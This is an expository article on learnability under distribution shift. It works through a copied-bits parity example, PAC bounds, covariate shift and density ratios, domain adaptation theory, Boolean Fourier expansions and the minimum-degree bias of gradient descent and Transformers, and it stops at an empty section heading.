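# Learnability and the training distribution: fitting concentrated data versus generalising beyond it

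## Learning a function from examples: the background

In supervised learning, a program receives inputs with their correct outputs and must return a function that gives correct outputs on other inputs. Well-developed theory covers the case where those other inputs come from the same source as the training inputs. When they come from a different source, a function that has made no errors so far can be useless, as a small example with strings of bits can show.

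Suppose every training input is a 20-bit string whose first ten bits are random and whose last ten copy them, so that bit 11 equals bit 1, bit 12 equals bit 2, and so on. The *parity* of a chosen set of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. The correct label of any 20-bit string is the parity of bits 1, 2 and 3. A learner trains on many of these copied strings and returns a rule that labels each string by the parity of bits 11, 12 and 13. This rule is right on all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 copied strings.

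Across all 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits, bits 11 to 13 carry no information about bits 1 to 3, so the rule gives the correct label on exactly half of them, which is no better than random guessing.

More training data of the same kind would not help, because the wrong rule fits all 1,024 copied strings perfectly. This isn't overfitting in the usual sense, where a function fits its sample but fails on fresh inputs from the same source. The wrong rule is exactly as simple as the correct one, and the data give no reason to prefer bits 1 to 3 over bits 11 to 13. Many other functions fit just as well.

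### Risk and the PAC criterion

Some notation makes the example precise. The *input space* $X$ is the set of all possible inputs, here the 20-bit strings. The *target function* $f$ assigns each input its correct label. The *function class* $F$ is a set of functions that the learner may assume contains $f$, for instance the 2²⁰ parities on 20 bits, one for each subset of positions. A *training sample* $S$ consists of $m$ pairs $(x, f(x))$, with each $x$ an independent draw from the training distribution. A *loss* $\ell$ is a penalty for a predicted label given the correct one; the simplest charges 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The *risk* of a learned function $h$ under a distribution $D$ is then its expected loss on inputs from $D$:

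$$R_D(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\ell(h(x), f(x))\big]$$

With the 0-1 loss, the risk is the probability of an error, as Pérez-Guijarro (2025) notes in *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing*, which allows the test distribution to differ from the training distribution. The subscript $D$ matters because the risk of $h$ is defined only with respect to a distribution. In the copied-bits example, the same $h$ and $f$ give a risk of 0 under the training distribution and 1/2 under the uniform one.

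The standard account of when learning has succeeded goes back to Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, and later became known as *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. A learner meets the criterion for a class $F$ if, for every target $f$ in $F$, every distribution $D$ on $X$ and every choice of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1, some finite sample size $m$ gives

$$\Pr_{S \sim D^m}\big[R_D(h_S) \le \varepsilon\big] \ge 1 - \delta,$$

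where $h_S$ is the function that the learner returns on sample $S$. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains why both tolerances are necessary. The error $\varepsilon$ has to be there because some inputs are so rare that no reasonable sample contains them, and $\delta$ because any sample can be unrepresentative through bad luck. Valiant's own definition was narrower than the formula above. It used a single parameter for both tolerances, and the learned program could miss a few positive cases but could never accept a negative one. It also limited the running time, about which more below.

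The formula uses $D$ twice, once as the source of the sample and once as the distribution over which the risk is averaged. PAC learning is often called "distribution-free", meaning that its guarantee holds for any $D$, provided that training and testing share it. Servedio defends this assumption as natural, using the example of an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rainforest. It would be unfair to blame the animal for choosing the wrong plants there.

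Still, the copied-bits learner satisfies the criterion, because its risk under its own training distribution is exactly 0 and therefore below $\varepsilon$. Any objection to it has to be about which distribution the test uses.

### Enough data and enough computing time

How large must $m$ be? For a finite class there is a short calculation. Suppose some function in $F$ has risk above $\varepsilon$. It labels a random training input correctly with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, so it gets through $m$ independent examples without a mistake with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Adding this up over the whole class, the chance that any such bad function survives is at most $|F|\,e^{-\varepsilon m}$, and that falls to $\delta$ once

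$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|F| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

For the parities on 20 bits, with both tolerances at 1%, this comes to 1,847 examples. Any learner that returns a parity consistent with that many examples is almost certainly right on 99% of further inputs from the same distribution. (The bound applies to the copied-bits distribution as well. It has nothing to say about which of several perfect fits comes out.)

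The number of examples needed depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, so even very large classes can be learned from relatively few examples. Pérez-Guijarro notes that a class of at most $2^{q(n)}$ functions on $n$ bits, with $q$ a polynomial, is learnable from a polynomial number of examples if computing time is unlimited.

Computing time is usually limited, though. Valiant required the learner to run in polynomial time, and used cryptography to argue that this requirement rules out learning some functions that are easy to compute. Consider a cipher with a secret key, and let the target be one bit of the encrypted message. If the key has 128 bits, the class contains 2¹²⁸ functions, and the formula above gives about 9,300 examples for 1% tolerances. That many examples determine the function almost completely, and an exhaustive search through the keys would eventually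 find one that fits. But if the cipher is secure, no feasible computation can even approximate the function from the examples, since doing so would amount to breaking the cipher. Valiant's version of the argument is stronger, because it applies even to a learner that may choose its own inputs and ask for their labels.

"Learnable" can mean that the examples contain enough information, or that some algorithm can extract that information in reasonable time. Medvedev, Attias and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning*, argue that extracting it in reasonable time is the real difficulty in deep learning. On their account, the number of examples a deep network needs corresponds to its number of parameters, which is often manageable, but the worst-case computation is provably hard. Success then depends on avoiding the worst case, and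 the distribution of the training inputs strongly affects whether that happens.

The algorithm is nearly always some form of gradient descent. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Gradient descent starts them at random values, then repeatedly calculates how a slight change in each would affect the average loss on the training sample and moves each a small step in the direction that lowers it. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch of examples at each step instead of the whole sample. Both versions need a smooth loss, such as the squared difference between output and label, because the 0-1 loss usually doesn't change when the parameters change slightly.

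### Entropy and covariate shift

The copied strings make up about a thousandth of the input space. Entropy gives a number for this kind of concentration that also works when a distribution has no sharp boundary. For a distribution $D$ on a finite space it is

$$H(D) = \sum_{x} D(x) \log_2 \frac{1}{D(x)},$$

where inputs of probability zero contribute nothing. With the logarithm to base 2 the unit is the bit; with the natural logarithm it is the nat, and one bit is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats.

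The uniform distribution on 20-bit strings gives every string probability $p = 2^{-20}$, so $-\log_2 p$ is 20 for each string and the entropy is 20 bits, or 13.86 nats. This is the maximum entropy for a distribution on these strings, and only the uniform distribution reaches it. The copied-bits distribution spreads its probability evenly over 1,024 strings, so $-\log_2 p$ is 10 for each of them and the entropy is 10 bits, or 6.93 nats. The difference between the two entropies, 10 bits, is the *entropy gap* of the copied-bits distribution.

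A distribution can be concentrated even when every string is possible. Suppose each of the last ten bits matches its partner only 99% of the time, independently of the others. All million strings are then possible, but the entropy rises only from 10 to about 10.8 bits.

Going from copied strings to arbitrary ones changes the inputs and leaves the labelling rule alone. The name for such a change is *covariate shift*. In symbols, with $X$ for the input and $Y$ for the label,

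$$P_{\text{test}}(X) \ne P_{\text{train}}(X), \qquad P_{\text{test}}(Y \mid X) = P_{\text{train}}(Y \mid X).$$

Medvedev and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that is trained on images from California but has to work on the streets of New York. The streets look different, but what counts as a pedestrian stays the same. If the rule itself changed between training and testing, however, a function could be right on the training inputs and wrong on the same inputs later, and no learner could be expected to handle this change without further information.

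Under covariate shift the best possible classifier stays the same in theory, as *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) observes, but minimising the training error can still lead to a poor one. The copied-bits example is an extreme case. The correct rule has zero risk under both distributions, so the learner faces no trade-off between them, but it cannot tell the correct rule from the wrong one.

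The textbook remedy for covariate shift is to weight each training example by $w(x) = P_{\text{test}}(x)/P_{\text{train}}(x)$, so that inputs common in testing but rare in training count more. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) states the assumption this requires, that the training distribution gives some probability to everything that can occur in testing. Copied strings violate this assumption badly, because over 99.9% of the uniform test distribution is on strings that never occur in training. Reweighting cannot correct for this because there are no examples of those strings to weight.

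With 99% copying, the assumption holds formally but is of little practical use. Strings with exactly five mismatched pairs make up about a quarter of the whole space, but a string of this kind appears only about once in 42 million training draws, and each one that appears needs a weight of roughly ten million.

### Boolean functions as sums of products

The remaining piece of background is a way of writing functions on bits that makes parities easy to handle. Functions from $n$ bits to one bit are *Boolean functions*, and the set of all $n$-bit strings is the *Boolean cube*. O'Donnell (2021), in the textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, mostly replaces the bit 0 by the number +1 and the bit 1 by −1. This looks backwards at first, but it turns the counting of set bits into multiplication: a product of coordinates equals −1 exactly when an odd number of them are −1. The parity over a subset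 $S$ of positions becomes

$$\chi_S(x) = \prod_{i \in S} x_i,$$

with the empty product equal to 1. In this coding the target in the copied-bits example is $x_1x_2x_3$ and the learner's rule is $x_{11}x_{12}x_{13}$.

Every Boolean function, and not only the parities, is a weighted sum of such products, in exactly one way:

$$f(x) = \sum_{S} \hat f(S)\, \chi_S(x), \qquad \hat f(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{uniform}}\big[f(x)\,\chi_S(x)\big].$$

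This is the *Fourier expansion* of $f$, and each weight $\hat f(S)$ measures how strongly $f$ correlates with one parity on uniform inputs. Logical AND on two bits makes a good small case. With −1 for "true", AND gives −1 on the input (−1, −1) and +1 on the other three. To find the weight on $x_1x_2$, multiply the output by $x_1x_2$ on each of the four inputs. The results are +1 once and −1 three times, with an average of −1/2. The same procedure for the other products gives

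$$\text{AND}(x_1,x_2) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 - \tfrac12 x_1x_2.$$

The squares of the four weights add up to 1, as they do for any function with values ±1.

The *degree* of a function is the number of coordinates in the longest product with a non-zero weight, as defined in O'Donnell's lecture notes (2012). AND on two bits has degree 2. The majority vote of three bits is $\tfrac12(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - x_1x_2x_3)$ and has degree 3. A parity over $k$ positions is a single product of degree $k$, so the parity of all 20 bits has the highest degree possible on the cube. However, a parity has degree 1 when bits are coded as 0 and 1 and arithmetic is modulo 2, because it is then a plain sum. "Degree" without qualification means the degree over the real numbers.

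The expansion also explains why the learner's rule did no better than a coin. For two functions with values ±1, the average of $f(x)g(x)$ is the share of inputs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. If $f$ and $g$ are different parities, any coordinate that occurs in both is squared and drops out of their product. At least one coordinate remains because the subsets differ, so the product is also a parity. Each remaining coordinate is +1 or −1 with equal chance, independently of the rest, so the average over the cube is zero. Two different parities therefore disagree on exactly half of all strings, however much their subsets overlap.

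All of that relies on uniform inputs. On copied strings, $x_4x_{14}$ is always 1, so multiplying any function by it changes none of the labels. For example, $x_1x_2x_3$ (degree 3) and $x_1x_2x_3x_4x_{14}$ (degree 5) give the same label on every training input but disagree on half of the cube.

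## What a good fit on concentrated data leaves undetermined

Multiplying by $x_4x_{14}$ is only one of many ways to change a function without changing its labels on copied strings. A Boolean function on 20 bits is a free choice of label for each of 1,048,576 strings, and the copied strings fix 1,024 of those choices. Even a learner that has seen every copied string with its correct label is left with

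$$2^{\,2^{20}-2^{10}} = 2^{1{,}047{,}552}$$

functions that fit perfectly, a number with about 315,000 decimal digits. Most of them are patternless, but some are as simple as the target. If the target is "bit 1", then "bit 11" also fits, and it is wrong on half of all strings.

A smaller function class leaves fewer functions that fit the data. Suppose the target is $x_1x_2x_3$ and the learner knows that it is a parity. A parity matches the target on the copied strings if it contains exactly one position from each of the first three pairs, and both or neither from each of the other seven. There are two options for each of the ten pairs, so 1,024 parities fit, and 1,023 of them are wrong on half the cube. If the learner also knows that the target uses only bits 1 to 10, only the target fits.

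For finite classes, *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) turns this into a general condition. If every two functions in the class disagree on some set of inputs with positive training probability, a large enough sample will almost certainly include an input from each of these sets. The first function in the class that fits the sample is then the target. If two functions agree wherever training inputs can fall, no learner can tell them apart, however large the sample.

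### Three meanings of "concentrated"

"Concentration" can mean at least three things, and whether two functions disagree with positive probability depends on which of these applies to the training data.

The copied strings have *confined support*, meaning that everything outside a small set has probability zero. Coordinates that never vary have the same effect, and so do real-valued inputs that all lie in a subspace. If a linear model with output $w_1x_1 + w_{11}x_{11}$ is trained only on inputs with $x_{11} = x_1$, the data determine only the sum $w_1 + w_{11}$. When that sum is 1, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1000, −999) all fit, but on an input with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_{11} = -1$ their outputs are 1, −1 and 1,999. So when outputs are real-valued, a model that fits the training data perfectly can have arbitrarily large errors on other inputs. A curved set, or manifold, is somewhat more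 informative. Inputs on the unit circle determine a linear function completely, but not a quadratic one, because adding any multiple of $x^2 + y^2 - 1$ changes nothing on the circle.

A distribution can also have *low entropy with full support*, as in the example with 99% copying. Infinite data would then determine the function on every input, but how much finite data determines depends on the class. Among parities, about 690 examples are enough to leave $x_1x_2x_3$ as the only one that fits, with 99% probability. Among all Boolean functions, the occasional mismatches help very little, because a function can be wrong on every string with three or more mismatched pairs, which is 94.5% of the cube, and still make only one error in about 8,800 training inputs.

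Finally, a distribution can cover nearly all inputs but have a few *rare regions*. Suppose the training inputs are uniform except that strings beginning with seven 1s, which make up 1/128 of the cube, turn up only once in a million draws. A function with low training error then also has low error on uniform inputs, because the rare region can add at most 0.78 percentage points. But the function may be wrong on every string in that region, in which case it would have 100% error on a test made up of such strings. The entropy gap gives almost no warning of this, since the training distribution has 19.99 bits of entropy out of a possible 20.

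### Why concentrated data are cheap to fit

Concentration makes it easy to perform well *on the training distribution*. Even a lookup table that stores every example and guesses on anything it hasn't seen can do so. After 5,000 draws from the copied strings, a new draw has less than a 1% chance of being missing from the table. For uniform 20-bit strings, the same coverage takes about five million draws. With 99% copying, 5,000 draws leave about 10% of the probability uncovered, most of it on strings with a single mismatch.

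The table has no notion of what the labels have to do with the bits, so its success comes entirely from repetition. Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, prove a bound that relies on repetition in the same way and therefore holds for models of any size. It concerns the *generalisation gap*, the risk of the learned function minus its average loss on the sample. For the gap to be small, their theorem needs four things:

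- The data points come from a countable set, which is always true on a computer.
- The draws are independent and from one distribution $Q$.
- The loss is bounded.
- The learner is deterministic and *symmetric*, meaning that its output depends on which examples are in the sample and how often each occurs, but not on their order.

Exhaustive search for the best fit meets the last condition, and so does gradient descent on the whole sample from a fixed starting point. The theorem does not cover SGD and Adam, the methods most used in practice, because they are random. Suzuki and Wang leave them to future work.

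The measure of concentration in the bound is the Rényi entropy, a family of entropies with a parameter $\alpha$:

$$H_\alpha(Q) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\ln \sum_z Q(z)^\alpha .$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is the logarithm of the number of possible data points, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 it becomes the ordinary entropy in nats. Larger values of $\alpha$ give less weight to rare points. For $m$ examples, a loss between 0 and 1, and any positive $\delta_1, \delta_2, \delta_3$, the gap is at most

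$$\sqrt{\frac{\Big(\kappa + \sqrt{\tfrac{m}{2}\ln\tfrac{2}{\delta_3}}\Big)\Big(3\ln m + \ln 2\pi + \ln\tfrac{1}{\delta_2}\Big) + \ln\tfrac{1}{\delta_1}}{2m}}, \qquad \kappa = \min_{0\le\alpha\le1} m^{\alpha} e^{(1-\alpha)H_\alpha(Q)},$$

with probability at least $1 - (\delta_1+\delta_2+\delta_3)$. The quantity $\kappa$ works as an effective number of different data points, and the bound becomes small once $m$ is much larger than that.

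The copied strings have $\kappa = 1{,}024$ once $m$ exceeds 1,024. With a million examples and each $\delta$ at 1%, the formula gives a gap of at most 25 percentage points. This is a weak guarantee, because a lookup table would almost certainly contain every copied string by then. For uniform strings, the same guarantee takes about 580 million examples. With 99% copying, $\kappa$ at a million examples is about 67,000 and the bound exceeds 1, so it gives no information. The constants are clearly loose, and the result is more interesting for its exponential scaling in the entropy.

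A matching lower bound suggests that the scaling is right. Suzuki and Wang show that for any learner with at most $n_0$ examples, some labelling and some distribution with $e^{H_\alpha}$ no larger than $2n_0$ give an expected error of at least 25%. The proof is a standard no-free-lunch argument on a set of $2n_0$ equally likely inputs. The learner doesn't see at least half of these inputs, and it can only guess their labels because the labels are arbitrary.

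The same theory accounts for the well-known observation that networks which generalise well on real labels fit random labels equally well but then fail on fresh data. Labels drawn uniformly at random from $k$ classes add $\ln k$ to the entropy and multiply the amount of data that suffices by about $k$. It is unclear whether low entropy explains the success of large models. Suzuki and Wang concede that estimating the Rényi entropy of a real data source would take at least as much data as learning from it.

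Like the PAC criterion, these results use the same distribution for the sample and the risk, so a learner can have zero gap on the copied strings and be wrong on all the others.

### From training risk to test risk

There is a simple condition under which low training risk does carry over. Let $D$ be the training distribution and $T$ the test distribution, with the same target, and write $L(x)$ for the loss of $h$ on input $x$, which is never negative. If $D$ gives positive probability to everything that can occur in testing, then

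$$R_T(h) = \sum_x T(x)\,L(x) = \sum_x D(x)\,\frac{T(x)}{D(x)}\,L(x) \;\le\; \Big(\max_x \frac{T(x)}{D(x)}\Big)\, R_D(h).$$

The test risk is at most the training risk times the largest ratio of test to training probability. The largest ratio alone cannot give a better bound, because all the errors of $h$ may lie where the ratio is largest.

If $T$ puts any probability where $D$ has none, the ratio there is infinite and the bound is vacuous. This ratio is the weight $w(x)$ used in reweighting, so the bound fails on copied strings for the same reason reweighting does. With 99% copying, the largest ratio is finite but about 10¹⁷, reached on strings where all ten pairs are mismatched.

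The same can happen with continuous inputs. Cho (2024), in *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning*, considers an image classifier whose training objects sit near the centre of the picture, with positions that follow a normal distribution of standard deviation 1. In testing, the objects cluster around a point 100 units away both horizontally and vertically. Both distributions give every position a positive density, but at the new centre the test density is $e^{10{,}000}$ times the training density, and the ratio grows without limit further out. According to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026), much of the literature on reweighting sets such cases aside by assuming either that the ratio is bounded or that the learner knows it exactly.

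The ratio can be very large even when the entropy gap is small. When the test distribution is uniform, the entropy gap is the *average* of $\log_2(D/T)$ over training inputs. The bound depends on the *maximum* of $T/D$ over all inputs, including those that training may almost never produce. The distribution with the rare region has an entropy gap of 0.01 bits but a largest ratio of about 7,800.

In that example the bound is far too pessimistic, and it helps to treat the bad region separately. For the 0-1 loss and any set $B$ of inputs,

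$$R_T(h) \le T(B) + \Big(\max_{x \notin B} \frac{T(x)}{D(x)}\Big) R_D(h),$$

which gives the 0.78% plus training error from before. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) does something similar for test inputs outside the training support. Its bound has a separate term for them, and its algorithm relies on that term being small. For copied strings and a uniform test, $T(B)$ would be 99.9%.

None of these bounds takes account of the function class, which can matter more than the ratio. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes the *discrepancy distance*, which compares two distributions using only the functions in the class $F$. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of functions in $F$, between the average loss between the two functions under one distribution and that under the other. If the target belongs to $F$, the test risk of any $h$ in $F$ differs from its training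 risk by at most this amount.

For the class of all parities, the discrepancy between copied and uniform strings is 1/2, because $x_1x_2x_3$ and $x_{11}x_{12}x_{13}$ always agree on copied strings but disagree on half of the uniform ones. For parities of the first ten bits, the discrepancy is 0, because any two different ones disagree on exactly half the inputs under both distributions. Training risk can therefore transfer perfectly even when the density ratio is infinite.

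Learning can also require many examples when the ratio is small. Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the input space gets larger, even under very strong assumptions about how the training and test distributions relate, and even with a small class that contains a correct rule for the test distribution. For example, the training inputs could be uniform on $n$-bit strings, half of which, scattered without any pattern, have label 1, while the test inputs are uniform on either the strings labelled 1 or those labelled 0. The largest ratio is then 2, and one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" is perfect in testing. A learner with labelled training strings and unlabelled test strings can tell which rule is correct only when some string appears in both samples. That takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ draws of each,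 which is 1,024 for 20 bits and about 10¹⁵ for 100. The transfer bound still holds, but it is useless here because each constant rule has a training risk of 1/2.

### Mixing in a little uniform data

If the problem is that some strings never occur in training, the obvious repair is to make them occur. Replace the training distribution $D$ by a mixture that takes 99% of its inputs from $D$ and 1% from the uniform distribution $U$:

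$$D' = 0.99\,D + 0.01\,U.$$

Every string now has at least a hundredth of its uniform probability, so the ratio $U/D'$ is at most 100, whatever $D$ was. The transfer bound becomes $R_U(h) \le 100\,R_{D'}(h)$. An error of 0.05% on the mixture therefore guarantees an error of at most 5% on uniform strings.

That requirement is much stricter than ordinary standards of accuracy. A function that is perfect on copied strings and no better than chance on all the others has an error just under 0.5% on the mixture. Someone who tests it on held-out data from the mixture will see an accuracy of about 99.5% and may well be satisfied. Testing directly on uniform strings takes far fewer strings. About 60 without a mistake give 95% confidence that the uniform error is below 5%. The same check on the mixture takes about 6,000 strings, because only about 60 of those are uniform.

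The guarantee also depends on the risk under the mixture, and a perfect fit to a sample from the mixture does not ensure that this risk is low. How hard it is to reach low risk again depends on the class. About 2,300 examples from the mixture rule out every wrong parity with 99% probability, although only about 23 of those examples are uniform strings. A lookup table would need about 240 million examples to reduce its uniform error to 5%, because the uniform examples among them must cover most of the cube.

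Correctly labelling inputs that don't occur naturally can also be hard in practice. Sometimes the existing labels can be reused. Cho notes that shifting a training image moves the object without changing what it is, so randomly shifted copies, with their old labels, cover positions that the original data lacked. This works because the designer already knows which changes don't affect the label. In the copied-bits example, the designer would need to know that changing bit 11 doesn't affect the label, which the data don't show.

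### No learner is safe against every shift

Without uniform data or some restriction on the target, no learner can guarantee anything beyond the copied strings, however many samples it sees. For any target $f$, let $f'$ be the function with the same labels on copied strings and the opposite label on every other string. Training samples look the same for both targets, so the learner returns the same $h$ for both (or, if it uses randomness, the same distribution over possible $h$). On any string that isn't copied, $h$ is right about one target and wrong about the other. Its average error rates on these strings for the two targets therefore add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

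An adversary can also keep the target fixed and choose the test distribution. If $h$ differs from $f$ on even one string, a test distribution that puts all its probability on that string gives a risk of 1. Only a learner that recovers the target exactly is safe from this, and *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) proves that for any fixed input distribution and a small enough sample, every learner fails to recover some labelling exactly. (A minimum entropy for the test distribution would rule out single-string tests, a possibility that comes up again with the case for maximum entropy.)

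Cho gives a harsher version, in which the inputs stay the same but the labels flip between training and test. A learner then loses on the test distribution whatever it gained on the training distribution, so it would have done better to learn nothing. Cho concludes that one has to say which shifts are allowed before asking whether a learner can cope with them. Flipping the labels is not covariate shift, but the conclusion holds for covariate shift too.

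*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) studies which assumptions are needed when the learner also receives unlabelled inputs from the test distribution. In the copied-bits example, these inputs would show that the copying stops, but not whether bits 1 to 3 or bits 11 to 13 determine the label. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) reports that for real-valued outputs, even assuming a linear target is not enough for a guarantee. A very rare test input may have an enormous label that could not be predicted from the training data, so the guarantee has to assume some limit on the size of test labels.

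The impossibility argument is about the worst target, or an average over all targets, so it doesn't imply that a real learner picks at random among the functions that fit. If every one of the $2^{1{,}047{,}552}$ fitting functions is equally likely to be the target, any learner has an expected error of exactly 50% outside the copied strings. This is true of a learner that chooses a fitting function at random and of one that always chooses the simplest, because almost all of those targets are patternless. On a simple target, though, the two learners' errors may differ enormously.

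*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes the no-free-lunch theorem as exposing an ambiguity in generalisation, and illustrates it with the made-up word "saferous", which means safe as long as some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition holds throughout training, every example of safe behaviour is also an example of saferous behaviour. The paper also proposes a test for whether the data or the algorithm is at fault when an image classifier recognises water birds by the water behind them. The test compares the classifier with a universal predictor whose performance is an upper limit for all feasible predictors. If the universal predictor makes the same mistake, the data is at fault, and if it doesn't, a better algorithm may be possible.

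Both situations occur with copied strings. No algorithm could reliably choose between $x_1x_2x_3$ and $x_{11}x_{12}x_{13}$ from the data alone. But a learner with almost any preference for simple functions will correctly choose $x_1x_2x_3$ over a function that agrees with it on copied strings and has random labels everywhere else. Such a preference is part of the learner's inductive bias.

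## Which of the fitting functions a learner settles on

For linear regression by gradient descent, a short calculation shows exactly which fitting function comes out. Let the inputs be vectors of $d$ real numbers and the target $w^* \cdot x$ for some fixed weight vector $w^*$, and suppose that all training inputs lie in a subspace $V$ with only $k$ dimensions. The model outputs $w \cdot x$, and the loss is half the squared difference. On a sample of $m$ inputs the gradient is

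$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \big(w\cdot x_i - w^*\cdot x_i\big)\,x_i .$$

This is a sum of multiples of training inputs, so it lies in $V$. Each step therefore changes only the part of $w$ in $V$, and the part orthogonal to $V$ keeps its initial value however long training lasts. Within $V$, gradient descent converges to the target if the training inputs span $V$ and the steps are small enough. The final weights are then $w^*_V + w^{(0)}_\perp$, the target's part in $V$ plus the initial weights' part orthogonal to $V$.

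Now test the model on isotropic inputs, whose coordinates are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1. Uniform ±1 strings are an example. The expected squared error is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot x-w^*\cdot x)^2\big]=\|w-w^*\|^2=\|w^{(0)}_\perp-w^*_\perp\|^2 .$$

When training starts from zero weights, the error on isotropic inputs is the squared length of the target's orthogonal part. If $w^*$ is a random vector of length 1, each dimension accounts for $1/d$ of its squared length on average, so the orthogonal part has an expected squared length of $1-k/d$. With $d=100$ and $k=10$, the expected error is 0.9. A model that always outputs 0 has an error of 1, so fitting the training inputs perfectly reduces the error on isotropic inputs by only a tenth. Starting from a random vector of length 1 raises the expected error to 1.8, because the leftover initial weights add another 0.9.

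All the weight vectors that fit have the same component in $V$, so the shortest is the one with no component orthogonal to $V$. Gradient descent from zero always finds it. In the earlier example, where the output is $w_1x_1 + w_{11}x_{11}$ and $x_{11}=x_1$ throughout training, any two weights that add up to 1 fit, and gradient descent from zero returns (½, ½). The weights (1, 0) fit the data equally well, so the preference for the shorter vector comes from the algorithm and its starting point.

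### Generalisation on the unseen

In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study the same question for functions on bits. They withhold part of the Boolean cube, train on all the remaining strings until the loss is practically zero, and measure the error on the withheld strings. Because the learner trains on every string outside the withheld part, there is no sampling error, and the result depends only on which fitting function the learner settles on. The copied strings are an extreme case, with 99.9% of the cube withheld.

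Their answer uses the Fourier expansion. The *degree profile* of a function on $d$ bits lists its total squared weight at each degree, from the highest down:

$$\Big(\sum_{|S|=d}\hat f(S)^2,\ \sum_{|S|=d-1}\hat f(S)^2,\ \dots,\ \hat f(\emptyset)^2\Big).$$

The majority of three bits has the profile (¼, 0, ¾, 0). Profiles are ordered like words in a dictionary, by the first entry that differs. The *minimum-degree interpolator* is the function with the smallest profile among all real-valued functions that match the target on every training string. It is unique because the average of two different functions with the same profile would have a smaller profile.

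Let the target be $x_1x_2$, and suppose that $x_2=1$ in every training string. Then every function

$$(1-\alpha)\,x_1+\alpha\,x_1x_2$$

fits, whatever the number $\alpha$. Its squared weight at degree 2 is $\alpha^2$, so the minimum-degree interpolator has $\alpha=0$ and is simply $x_1$. It is correct whenever $x_2=1$ and has the wrong sign whenever $x_2=-1$. A learner that returns it is right on half of all uniform strings, and wrong on every string of the half that training left out.

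For the copied strings with target $x_1x_2x_3$, no function of degree below 3 fits, but eight different products of degree 3 do, one for each way of taking a single bit from each of the first three pairs. Putting all the weight on one of them gives a squared weight of 1 at degree 3, while spreading it evenly gives only ⅛. The minimum-degree interpolator is therefore

$$\frac{x_1+x_{11}}2\cdot\frac{x_2+x_{12}}2\cdot\frac{x_3+x_{13}}2 .$$

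On a uniformly random string, this function equals the target if all three pairs match, which happens one time in eight, and is 0 otherwise. So this learner wouldn't choose between bits 1 to 3 and bits 11 to 13.

Why should gradient descent prefer low degrees? The reason is easiest to see in the *random features model*, a network with one hidden layer whose units have fixed random weights of typical size $1/\sqrt d$. Training changes only the output weights. This makes it linear regression on a large number of random functions, and gradient descent from zero again finds the shortest output weights that fit. The squared Fourier weight of a typical unit on a product of $k$ bits is of order $d^{-k}$, so building such a product out of the units takes output weights with a squared length of order $d^k$. Leaving constants aside, the function with parameter $\alpha$ above costs

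$$(1-\alpha)^2 d+\alpha^2 d^2,$$

which is smallest at $\alpha = 1/(d+1)$. For strings of 15 bits this is about 0.06, and it vanishes as the strings get longer.

Abbe and colleagues prove that the random features model converges to the minimum-degree interpolator as the number of units and the string length grow. The result requires the target and the withheld region to depend on only a fixed number of bits, and the activation function (the non-linear function each unit computes) not to underweight any relevant degree.

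They also prove the rule for two kinds of linear network, "diagonal" ones with two or more layers and fully connected ones with two layers. The proofs cover only linear targets with a single frozen bit, and they require small random initial weights. Here the rule means that the constant term takes over the contribution of the frozen bit. If the target is $x_1+x_2$ and $x_2$ is always 1, the network learns $x_1+1$, which has a squared error of 4 when $x_2=-1$. Ordinary linear regression with a constant term, started from zero, instead learns $x_1+\tfrac12+\tfrac12x_2$, with a squared error of only 1 on the same strings, because the constant and the weight on $x_2$ receive the same gradient at every step and so end up equal. The deeper network can represent the same functions and fits the data equally well, but it reaches a different one because its last constant term learns quickly while products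 of several tiny weights are still close to zero.

The evidence for Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, is experimental. In a Transformer's *attention* layers, each position in the input takes in a weighted mixture of information from other positions. Abbe and colleagues trained encoder-only Transformers, in which every position can attend to every other, on strings of 15 bits and averaged the results over ten runs. With target $x_1x_2$ and the combination (−1, −1) withheld, the minimum-degree interpolator is $x_1+x_2-1$, which agrees with the target on the three remaining combinations. The Transformers learned a function very close to this interpolator, which equals −3 on the withheld combination, where the correct value is 1.

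A harder target was the sum of all 15 products of three neighbouring bits, with the bits arranged in a circle. Strings starting with three −1s were withheld from training. The Transformers replaced the one affected product with lower-degree terms and had an average squared error of 8.14. This is close to the exact minimum-degree interpolator's average of 8 over all strings. The interpolator is off by 8 on each withheld string, a squared error of 64, and these strings make up an eighth of the total.

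Training on short problems and testing on long ones fits the same scheme. Suppose that the training strings have at most $r$ entries equal to −1. Abbe and colleagues show that exactly one function of degree at most $r$ then fits any given target. If the target is a parity of $k$ bits with $k>r$, the minimum-degree interpolator has a squared error above $\binom{k-1}{r}^2$. For the parity of 15 bits and $r=10$ this exceeds a million. (A polynomial that matches a rapidly alternating function on a limited range can take enormous values outside it.)

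### Exceptions to the minimum-degree rule

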